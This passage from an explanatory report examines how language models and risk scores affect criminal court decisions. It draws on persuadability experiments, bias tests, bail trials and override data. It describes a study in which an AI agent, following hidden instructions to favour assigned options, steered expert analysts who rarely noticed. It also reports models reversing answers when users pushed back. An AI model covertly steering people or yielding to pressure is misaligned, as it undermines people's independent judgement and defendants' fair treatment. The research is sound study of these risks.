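The argument does work for a model that matches the judges' average exactly. Its error can never be larger than the judges' average error, because their mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. But averaging can't remove a mistake that the judges share. If they are all too harsh on one kind of defendant, the model will be too harsh on every such defendant. Because it is consistent, none of them will have the chance of getting a more lenient judge by luck.

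The study is decent evidence that a model could reduce how much a defendant's outcome depends on which judge hears the case. But it used only two invented cases, which are too few to show that a model distinguishes well between defendants or treats groups equally.

### How much the better argument matters

Courts also want models to analyse the arguments on each side. A model should be open to a good argument, but its conclusion should not depend too much on which side has the better writer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases in which the judges had disagreed, so that competent lawyers could support either side.

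Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. A wider range of models, including three of the four advocates, then acted as judges. Each judge model received the facts and two arguments by different advocates, and decided who should win. Because the researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, an advocate that kept winning must have done so because of its arguments, not the merits of the cases. The experiment covered 20 judge set-ups and 24,000 decisions.

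The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge model. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, beat GPT-4o, the weakest, between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the two parties to see whether the result changed. In another test, they gave the model only an argument against the conclusion it had reached on its own, either in a new conversation or as a reply to its earlier answer. The table gives the results for five of the set-ups.

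| Judge model | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when order reversed | Changed its mind, fresh conversation | Changed its mind, reply to its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
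| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano was close to guessing. It changed its result 58% of the time when the order was reversed, and tossing a coin would change the result half the time. Its persuadability figure is the lowest in the first column, but a low figure is reassuring only if the model also gives stable answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answer when given the opposing argument in a fresh conversation, but did so more than half the time when a user challenged its earlier answer. If court staff discuss a case with a tool instead of asking once, a clerk who disputes its answer could get the one they hoped for, and the judge might see only the final version.

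It is unclear how much of the persuasion came from good legal points and how much from style. Giving an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case helped it slightly, which suggests that content played some part. But neither of the two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments rated GPT-4o's as the weakest, although the judge models consistently found them the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings aren't a reliable standard either.

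These results don't give an error rate for criminal courts, because the researchers deliberately chose close cases, and a model should be harder to sway when the law is clear. The experiment also used appeals between all kinds of parties, although Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* (2026) described it as an AI prosecutor against an AI defence. Still, Suttle told Legal Futures that a model doing "research and case analysis" shapes a judge's decision even if the model doesn't make the decision. If a well-funded prosecution files a polished brief and an overworked defence lawyer files two pages, the tool's analysis could favour the prosecution for that reason alone.

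### Status, sympathy and simulated jurors

A model may also respond to details it should ignore. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for the **halo effect**, in which one impressive trait affects unrelated judgements. The study also covered the **virtuous victim effect**, the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has harmed them.

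In one scenario, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The models rated the student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke it, while people in an earlier experiment rated victims about 0.5 points higher than non-victims. A summary that praises the victim may therefore reflect the harm rather than anything the victim did.

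The halo effects were mixed. For the same discrimination, all five models ordered a prestigious company to pay 1.6 to 3 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with 3 times in the human benchmark. An expert witness's university affected the models' answers much less than it affected people's. In an embezzlement case, DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced a doctor to about a year longer than a receptionist. For the other models that answered, the two sentences differed by about three months or less, with some models giving the doctor the longer sentence and others the receptionist.

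Liu ran each prompt only ten times, and the answers varied widely, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards against companies ranging from $20 million to $325 million. The comparison with people is also rough, because the human figures came from separate studies that used different stories. A court could use the study to choose which details to vary in its own tests, such as the defendant's job and the expert's employer, but the study can't establish how large the effects are.

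Sympathy for the defendant may affect models less than it affects people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. According to Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and was less influenced by sympathy than the judges. That is an advantage when an appeal depends on a point of law. At sentencing, though, an abusive childhood or a sick child at home may be a legitimate reason for a lighter sentence, and a model that disregards such facts would make a mistake.

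In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2023 mock-jury experiment about a sexual assault, using GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of people. The researchers varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and how long the accuser had waited to report, and collected 2,304 responses. Both the models and the people in the original experiment judged white defendants more harshly than Black defendants, and leaned more toward guilt when there were five allegations instead of one. Only the models leaned more toward guilt when the accuser had reported sooner.

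The models put the probability of guilt at 64 out of 100 on average, compared with 59 for people, but they returned guilty verdicts 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. The models seem to have applied a higher threshold for conviction. Their ratings alone would therefore make them look harsher than people, even though their verdicts were more lenient. An assessor should test the exact output that the judge will receive.

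These verdicts also make it hard to claim that language models favour the prosecution in general. The lean towards the prosecution in Pulvino and colleagues' memos may be specific to the older model, the charging decision or the prompts.

### The reply that people do the same

One could reply that human judges, clerks and jurors have these weaknesses too. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), Bessis, Wills and colleagues cite work in which the order of evidence swayed legal professionals, including judges. They also found strong order effects in GPT-4o and similar but weaker ones in GPT-5.2. Better prompts did not reliably remove these effects.

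The reply has some merit. A court that rejects a tool will still have someone summarise the file, and that person may be tired, rushed or prejudiced. An assessor can also run a model a thousand times on the same file to measure its bias, which nobody can do with a judge.

But researchers often lack human results to compare with the models'. Suttle acknowledges that nobody knows whether the models in the persuasion experiment were more or less persuadable than human judges. An effect of the same size can also be worse in a model than in a person. Clerks have different biases, and a defence lawyer may notice that one courtroom is harsher than the next. If every courtroom uses the same tool, its bias affects every defendant, and lawyers have no courtroom without it to compare. The judge still makes the decision, so the tool's bias may add to the judge's own, depending on how judges respond to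 what they read.

### How to check what a tool writes

The assessor should begin with closed files, such as 50 from Black defendants and 50 from white defendants. Two lawyers, one with prosecution experience and one with defence experience, list the aggravating and mitigating facts in each file before anyone sees a summary. They also mark any fact that could decide the case, such as an alibi or an unlawful search, because a summary that includes nine trivial facts but omits the alibi could otherwise score 90%.

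The tool then summarises each file, and reviewers who don't know the defendant's race count the facts that remain in the summary. The figures in this hypothetical example are the average share of facts the tool kept.

| | Aggravating facts kept | Mitigating facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 82% | 55% |
| White defendants | 81% | 68% |

The tool drops more mitigating facts than aggravating ones for everyone, and the imbalance is worse for Black defendants. If the share of mitigating facts kept has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across files, the standard error of the 13-point gap is

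25 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 5 points

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 23 points. The files themselves differ, so the assessor should also change only the race and name in each file and repeat the count. Court staff should summarise some of the same files, because the tool may still omit less than they do.

The reviewers should also compare the wording with the record and count how often the model states an allegation as fact, drops a "might", or changes a neutral verb such as "said" to "admitted". They should note whether the mitigating facts come early or in the last line.

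Next, the assessor runs each file through the model about 20 times. If Cole's hospital stay appears in 12 of 20 summaries, whether the judge learns of it depends largely on luck, and a single test run could have made the tool look more or less reliable than it is.

The assessor then has the tool summarise the same file three times, for the prosecution, the defence and the court. The emphasis may reasonably differ between the first two, but all three should include any decisive fact. If the court's summary closely resembles the prosecution's and not the defence's, the tool is not neutral by default. When the tool analyses a motion, the assessor should also swap the order of the two briefs, and replace each in turn with a less polished one that makes the same legal points. If either change alters the tool's recommendation, the recommendation is too unstable to give to a judge.

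An assessor can test whether the tool finds legal problems by adding one to some files, as Pulvino and colleagues did. The assessor should record separately whether the tool mentions the problem and whether its recommendation changes, since a memo can mention an unlawful search and still recommend charges.

Finally, the reviewers should check that each recommendation follows from the text above it. Suttle and Lillis noticed that judge models occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning in favour of the other. In the simulated-juror experiment described earlier, Wu had the model compare each verdict with its stated reasons and redo any that didn't match. A court tool could do the same, but it should keep the rejected drafts. Frequent mismatches are a sign that the tool is unreliable, and the final text would hide them.

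## What happened when judges were given risk scores

A risk tool can pass every test on its own and still have no effect on decisions, because the judge may ignore it. A court needs to know whether a score predicts well, whether it predicts better than the judge, and whether judges who see it decide better than judges who don't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Suppose a score is right about 75 defendants in 100 and the judge is right about 70. If the judge follows the score only when the two already agree, the judge will still be right about only 70.

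The best evidence on whether risk scores improve judges' decisions comes from studies of actuarial scores, mainly the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on nine facts about their age and record. There appears to be no comparable experiment with a language model in a courtroom.

### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or to require cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first field trial of how a risk score affects these decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them if the case number was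 even, and the judge decided without the printout if it was odd. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so the two groups of cases should have differed only by chance.

The early analysis covers 1,891 people.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
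| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The middle row shows the number of errors of the first kind. Errors of the second kind can't be counted, because nobody knows what the people in the bottom row would have done on a signature bond.

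Because cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would have avoided arrest on a signature bond. The share of cases that ended with a signature bond and no arrest was 0.7 percentage points higher when the judge saw the score. Needless cash bail for such people must therefore have fallen by about 0.7 points, even though nobody can say how common it was.

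In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to a slightly updated version of the data. They found no significant change in either kind of error, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. But with 1,891 cases and an arrest rate of about 28%, the margin of error on a difference in arrest rates is about 4 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a real fall of 3 points, which would matter to a court.

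Those cases were about 40% of the total. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. New arrest rates were almost identical, at 28% with the score and 27% without. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

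Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guess. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, since rates of missed hearings rose only modestly with the score. The other is that bail had very little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. For the other 95%, the choice of bond made no difference, so even a perfect score could not have improved their outcomes. If this is right, the trial's result partly reflects the weakness of bail, and a score might achieve more if the court used it to assign something more effective.

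Without waiting for these results, the county planned to start printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, four years before the final report (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### What an unchanged average can hide

In the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published, the judge's decision agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 75.5% of cases where the judge had. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in the trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but that figure is the rate of agreement in cases where the judge had not seen them.

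Agreement rates alone are a nearly useless measure of a risk tool's influence on judges. New York City's tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of cases between 2021 and 2023, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*. A judge who never looked at the tool and released everyone without conditions would have agreed with it 88% of the time.

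The Dane County counts also show why the overall rate of cash bail barely moved.

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail, score hidden | Cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge became more lenient where the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended leniency and harsher where it recommended cash bail. The two shifts cancelled out, so someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the judge had ignored the score.

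Something similar may have happened with men and women. The share of women who had to post cash bail was 21% without the score and 16% with it, while the share of men rose from 26% to 28%. Imai and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, but the data included only 400 women, and either change could be due to chance.

A trial can also make a score look less influential than it is. A judge who sees the PSA in every second case may start to consider the same nine facts in the other cases, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design changes the effect it measures, and notes that the early analysis looked at a single judge. That analysis can't show whether other judges would react the same way.

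Judges differ a lot in how they decide similar cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. A magistrate's own decisions in similar cases matched 76% of the time, but different magistrates' decisions matched only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. If a risk score made one of those two more lenient and the other harsher, the county's average could stay the same.

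### The Utah trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases from four Utah counties. The score had a larger effect in this trial than in the first. Judges released 18.3% of people without requiring cash bail when they did not see the score, and 23.6% when they did.

The PSA probably moved Utah judges towards release because they were much harsher than the PSA, which recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. In Dane County, the PSA was harsher than the judges. The same instrument can therefore push one court towards release and another towards bail, depending on how harsh the judges already are and on the local policy that turns scores into recommendations.

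Utah's procedure may have mattered too. Judges there made the first decision from a file, with no hearing and no arguments from lawyers. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they looked up. A score may have more influence when judges have so little other information. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a court that plans to use a tool for decisions made from a file shouldn't assume that its judges will resist the scores as much as Wisconsin's did.

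The extra releases did not clearly lead to more crime. Combining the paper's figures for each type of case gives a two-year rearrest rate of roughly 16% without the score and 17% with it, a difference that chance could explain. Whether the score improved the judges' decisions depends on how bad one thinks it is to require cash bail from someone who didn't need it. Imai and colleagues found that the more harm they attributed to cash bail, the wider the range of assumptions under which giving judges the score was the better policy.

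### A language model on the Dane County cases

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the court would have done without a judge. Following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The researchers then gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the PSA's inputs for each person and told it to act as a Dane County judge. Llama 3's decisions were also harsher than the real judge's, with more needless cash bail and more errors overall.

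The comparison is rather unfair because the model had only a list of facts, while the judge also had a police affidavit and heard from the lawyers. Llama 3 is also long out of date. But this is one of the few tests of a language model against real decisions with known outcomes, and it gives courts a reason to check whether newer models are also harsh.

### Overrides in Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk people out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

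Overrides are a large part of the reason. The tool was supposed to make sentencing more lenient for low-risk people, but *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that judges in the Virginia research rejected 57% of the tool's recommendations to divert someone from prison and only 27% of recommendations against diversion. In a simulation in which judges always followed the advice, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending was slightly higher.

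The overrides also followed a pattern. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, age, marital status and employment were associated with lenient overrides, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied. Racial bias is an obvious explanation for the longer sentences, though judges also see facts that the researchers don't. Stevenson and Doleac say more cautiously that the overrides suggest judges had objectives other than the one the tool was designed for. For example, a judge may be lenient with a 19-year-old because of their youth, even though youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending.

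The tool's influence in Virginia declined over the years. Something similar happened in Kentucky after a 2011 law made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. Megan Stevenson found that judges' use of the assessments rose sharply and then, as official support waned, fell just as sharply. An effect measured in the first six months may therefore be much larger than the effect five years later.

Kentucky recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright argues that a recommendation can change decisions by changing the judge's incentives as well as by providing information. If a release goes wrong, a judge who followed official advice can point to that advice, while a judge who had none takes the blame. But some judges followed the lenient recommendations more than others, and the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores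 widened.

This can happen even if no judge treats the races differently. In a hypothetical example, two judges each see 100 low-risk defendants. Before the policy, each grants lenient bail to half of them. Afterward, one grants it to 90% and the other still grants it to half.

| | Judge who follows the advice (90%) | Judge who ignores it (50%) | Lenient bail overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 80 | 20 | 82 of 100 |
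| Black defendants | 20 | 80 | 58 of 100 |

Both groups are better off than before, but there is now a gap of 24 percentage points between them, where before there was none. Auditors would find nothing wrong with the score or with any individual judge, so the court has to compare outcomes across the whole county.

### Which judges override well

A judge may have good reason to override a score, such as knowing that the defendant has just threatened a witness or that the missed hearing in the record was a clerical error. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues found that simple rules could reproduce most magistrates' decisions, but that between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases fitted no good rule. They read the records for a sample of these cases, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county or a detail missing from the database.

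Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied which judges use such information well. Using the random assignment of cases to judges, they found that some of the 62 judges in their sample did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. They then used case reports to collect details the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived out of state.

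As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results, the better judges were significantly less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct very well. Adding the new details to a statistical model made it better at predicting the better judges' decisions and worse at predicting the worse judges' decisions. So the better judges seem to have been responding to real information in the file, and the worse judges to something else. With 62 judges, the evidence is only suggestive, but it gives courts something specific to look for in the reasons judges give.

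Angelova and colleagues also found that judges were more likely to override the scores with harsher decisions after a shocking local event, such as the arrest of an unrelated released defendant for a violent crime, even though such an arrest is not evidence about the next defendant.

### Experiments with invented or simplified cases

*Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports a controlled experiment in which judges sentenced a defendant in a written case. The researchers varied whether judges saw a risk assessment and whether the defendant was relatively poor or well off. The same risk information made judges more likely to imprison the poorer defendant and less likely to imprison the richer one.

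This result should worry a court that has tested only its tool, because the tool's output was identical for both defendants. The judges may have read the same level of risk as a reason for caution in one case and as something the defendant could manage in the other. The experiment shows how an unbiased score can still widen a gap in how judges treat defendants. Because the case was invented, it can't establish how large the effect would be in real sentencing, where the judge meets the defendant and has more information.

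Other experiments used members of the public. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in 7% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where participants already agreed with the advice and so could not move towards it. If they already agreed in 80% of cases, 7% would be about a third of the cases where they disagreed.

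Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still considerably less accurately than the algorithm. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. Lay people have no caseload or professional experience and face no press scrutiny, so these studies are weaker evidence about judges than the trials are.

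### Pooled results from before-and-after studies

Most courts that adopted a risk assessment never ran a randomized trial, so researchers compare decisions before and after adoption. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending.

An odds ratio multiplies the odds of an event, p / (1 − p), so its effect on the event's rate depends on how common the event was. If courts jailed 40% of people before, the odds were 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. An odds ratio of 0.63 lowers the odds to 0.42, a rate of about 30%. If 30% of people reoffended before, an odds ratio of 0.85 lowers the rate to about 27%.

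A drop from 40% to 30% in the share of people in jail would be a big success, much better than any result in the Wisconsin trial. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts also usually make other changes when they adopt a tool. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, pretrial release increased after the county adopted the PSA, and judges set conditions consistent with the recommendations 61% of the time. Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development, but its *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* acknowledges that the PSA's effect is hard to separate from those of other reforms and a change in the court's culture.

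Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently. They too found few good studies, so their review doesn't rule out a gap like the one Albright found.

### How judges talk about scores

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) is based on interviews, conducted between July 2022 and July 2023, with 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large US courts. The judges used the scores when it suited the situation, and few trusted or ignored them completely.

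Lack of time was one reason to rely on a score. One judge wanted to understand why a defendant had scored high before accepting the recommendation, but admitted to going straight to the number when there was no time to read the file. That is a problem because a rushed judge is the least likely to notice that the score is based on a mistake.

Judges also disregarded scores that conflicted with their own view of the charge. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with 0.1 grams of crack cocaine, because the score came from a long criminal history. The same judge detained a defendant with a low score who was accused of using a gun with an extended magazine. Both decisions are defensible, since many risk scores leave out weapons, and old convictions may be a poor guide to what a person in their sixties will do. But if judges decide case by case when to use the score, the court loses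 much of the consistency it hoped to gain.

Judges also face public pressure, since they may end up on the news if they release someone who goes on to hurt a person but hear nothing more if they detain someone harmless. One judge described citing the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say they were ruling "despite" it. Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions.

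Interviews can't show how often any of this happens, and judges may not know what influenced them. The study still matters to defence lawyers when they read a judge's written reasons. The judge may have decided first and cited a high score afterwards, so the citation doesn't prove that the score changed the outcome.

### Are fears of automation bias overstated?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think fears that judges will defer too much to risk scores are probably overstated. Judges often override recommendations, the one trial the two reviewed found no change in errors, and in Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* likewise says that judges frequently ignore the recommendations, and that adopting the tools has therefore done little to reduce cash bail and detention. On this reading, a court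 that adopts a score should worry more about wasting money than about judges deferring too much to it.

The other interpretation is that small average effects hide differences in how the scores were used. Scores moved judges in opposite directions in Dane County, widened a racial gap in Kentucky and, in hypothetical cases, hurt poor defendants while helping richer ones. An overall detention rate would not show any of these effects.

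The two readings are compatible, and the evidence for modest average effects is good. The evidence against automation bias is weaker than it appears. The term means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy justifies, so a high override rate doesn't rule it out. In Dane County, the PSA seems to have been poor at separating people by risk, yet a high score for new arrests still reduced the use of signature bonds by 13 percentage points, with no improvement in arrests. That could be a mild form of automation bias.

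Deference also depends on who is deciding. *Risk Assessment as Policy* contrasts judges with US immigration officers, who almost never overrode their tool's recommendations to detain, and suggests that they may have lacked the independence to do so. A probation officer who must justify every departure from the tool's recommendation to a manager may behave more like the immigration officers than like a judge.

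It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to language models. Judges can disregard a risk score, but if they have read only a model's summary of the file, they can't correct for omissions they don't know about.

### What to record once a score is in use

A court can most easily find out how a tool affects its decisions by withholding the output from judges in a random share of cases, as Dane County did. Without this comparison, the court can count how often judges override the tool but can't tell how many decisions would have been the same if they hadn't seen its output.

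For each case, the court should record the recommendation, the decision, the judge's reason for any departure, and whether the judge saw the output before deciding. It should then count harsher and more lenient overrides separately, and compare override rates between groups with the same score. Suppose judges reject a recommendation of release for 30 of 200 Black defendants (15%) and 16 of 200 white defendants (8%) who have the same score. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 13 percentage points. The court should then break the figures down by judge. If every judge overrides more often for Black defendants, their recorded reasons may explain why. If no individual judge does, the gap probably comes from differences between courtrooms, as in the Kentucky example, and the remedy is to get judges to apply the same policy.

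The court should repeat the count every year, because a score's influence can fade, and should count the weeks after a notorious crime separately. Checking whether overrides were right is harder. Because of selective labels, the court can see when a lenient override goes wrong but not when a harsh one does, so a simple tally of errors will make leniency look worse than harshness.

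## Testing how a model's text changes a judge's view of a defendant

A judge can set aside a risk score, which is a single number, more easily than a model's written text, which can change what the judge believes happened. The text supplies reasons that the judge may adopt, and it often describes the defendant's character. A busy judge may also read the text before the case file and then let it influence how they interpret the file.

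Cole, the invented defendant, pushed a man outside a bar. A summary that opens with "Cole became aggressive outside a bar" adds to the account of that night, whereas a score of 4 out of 6 does not. A judge who reads the summary first may treat the witness's report of threats as an excuse. If the judge then copies "became aggressive" into the ruling, an appeal court will take it for the judge's own finding.

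A court therefore can't assume that text will have the modest average effects that scores had. It needs experiments in which people read the text and then decide.

### Anchoring, automation bias and framing

**Anchoring** is the influence of a number seen first on a later judgement, even when the number is irrelevant. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues, people threw two dice and then sentenced a shoplifter. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average sentence was 5.28 months when the dice came to 3 and 7.81 months when they came to 9. It also notes that Englich's research found anchoring even in experienced legal professionals. The difference in average sentences, 2.53 months, was about 42% of the 6-point difference between the dice totals.

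The dice experiment shows that a number can change the sentence a judge gives even when it contains no information about the case. A model's recommendation may contain real information, so a judge who moves towards it may be right to do so.

Experience may not do much to prevent anchoring. The Transmitter describes a study in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience valued homes after seeing manipulated listing prices. They anchored on the prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it.

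Numbers in a prompt can sway a model too. Imperatrice and colleagues gave a shoplifting case and a dice total to Jev, an AI model that returns choices and scores instead of text. Moving the total from 3 to 9 raised its sentence by 0.3 months, far less than the effect in people. But if a prosecutor's demand for 18 months raises a model's recommendation, a judge who has read the same demand may mistake the recommendation for independent support for it.

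According to *AI-Assisted Judging* (Sivri, 2025), **automation bias**, or trusting a machine's output too much, is strongest when people are overloaded or lack expertise. It can also affect experts. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, described in The Transmitter, the six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. The evidence on judges comes mainly from the field studies of scores, in which judges often overrode them. Those studies don't show how often a judge would notice an error in a summary.

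**Framing** is the effect of describing the same facts in different ways. In the classic experiment, which Imperatrice and colleagues cite, 72% of people chose a guaranteed outcome over a gamble when the options were described as gains, compared with 22% when the same options were described as losses. Judges seem somewhat more resistant. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges and found that framing affected their views on settling a civil case, but less than it affects other people.

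A pretrial tool can report the same risk as "25% likely to be arrested again" or "75% likely to stay arrest-free", and either wording frames the result. If the tool writes prose, every sentence involves similar framing choices.

### What experiments with language models have measured

In the largest experiment with judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law instead of the training, and the third took only the general course.

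Judges trained to use the tool used it about four times as much as judges who took only the general course. They used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions. Telkom University's *pakistani judges give their verdict on judgegpt* (2026) also reports that training lowered the share of inappropriate delegation. At the median level of exposure to trained judges with the tool, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeal rates fell slightly.

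Fewer appeals are weak evidence that the tool didn't harm defendants, because people can't appeal against an influence they don't know about. The trial came closest to measuring judges' views of defendants when it checked their written opinions for gender bias and pro-Muslim bias, and it found little systematic change. That is somewhat reassuring about the language of rulings, but a judge can write neutrally and still think a particular defendant is dangerous.

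*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, an algorithm, or a person who had consulted an algorithm. The experiments measured how fair participants thought each procedure was, not their view of the defendant.

We found no experiment that measured how a language model's text changes a judge's view of a defendant. The closest evidence is about data analysts.

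### The analysts who followed their AI agent

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, in which analysts chose the outcome measure their AI agent favoured. The 50 participants were specialists in estimating cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, working out whether an invented farm cooperative should expand or end an advice programme.

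The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent's hidden instructions also told it to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

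Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's lean on the recommendation itself moved the results by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the four randomly assigned leans on the earlier choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Small earlier choices may therefore settle a decision that the person believes they made at the end. In a court, these could include which facts a summary puts first.

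The participants' own accounts understated the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

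These results may overstate the danger for courts. The researchers chose decisions with no wrong answer, so following the agent was not a mistake. A judge might be more resistant to a tool when the case file contradicts it. The agent also did much of the work, and a tool that provides a one-page summary has less opportunity to persuade. AI help had benefits too, since 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without it had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it.

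But many bail decisions also have two defensible answers. A court that asks judges whether a tool influenced them should expect many to say no, including some it did influence.

### A trial with judges

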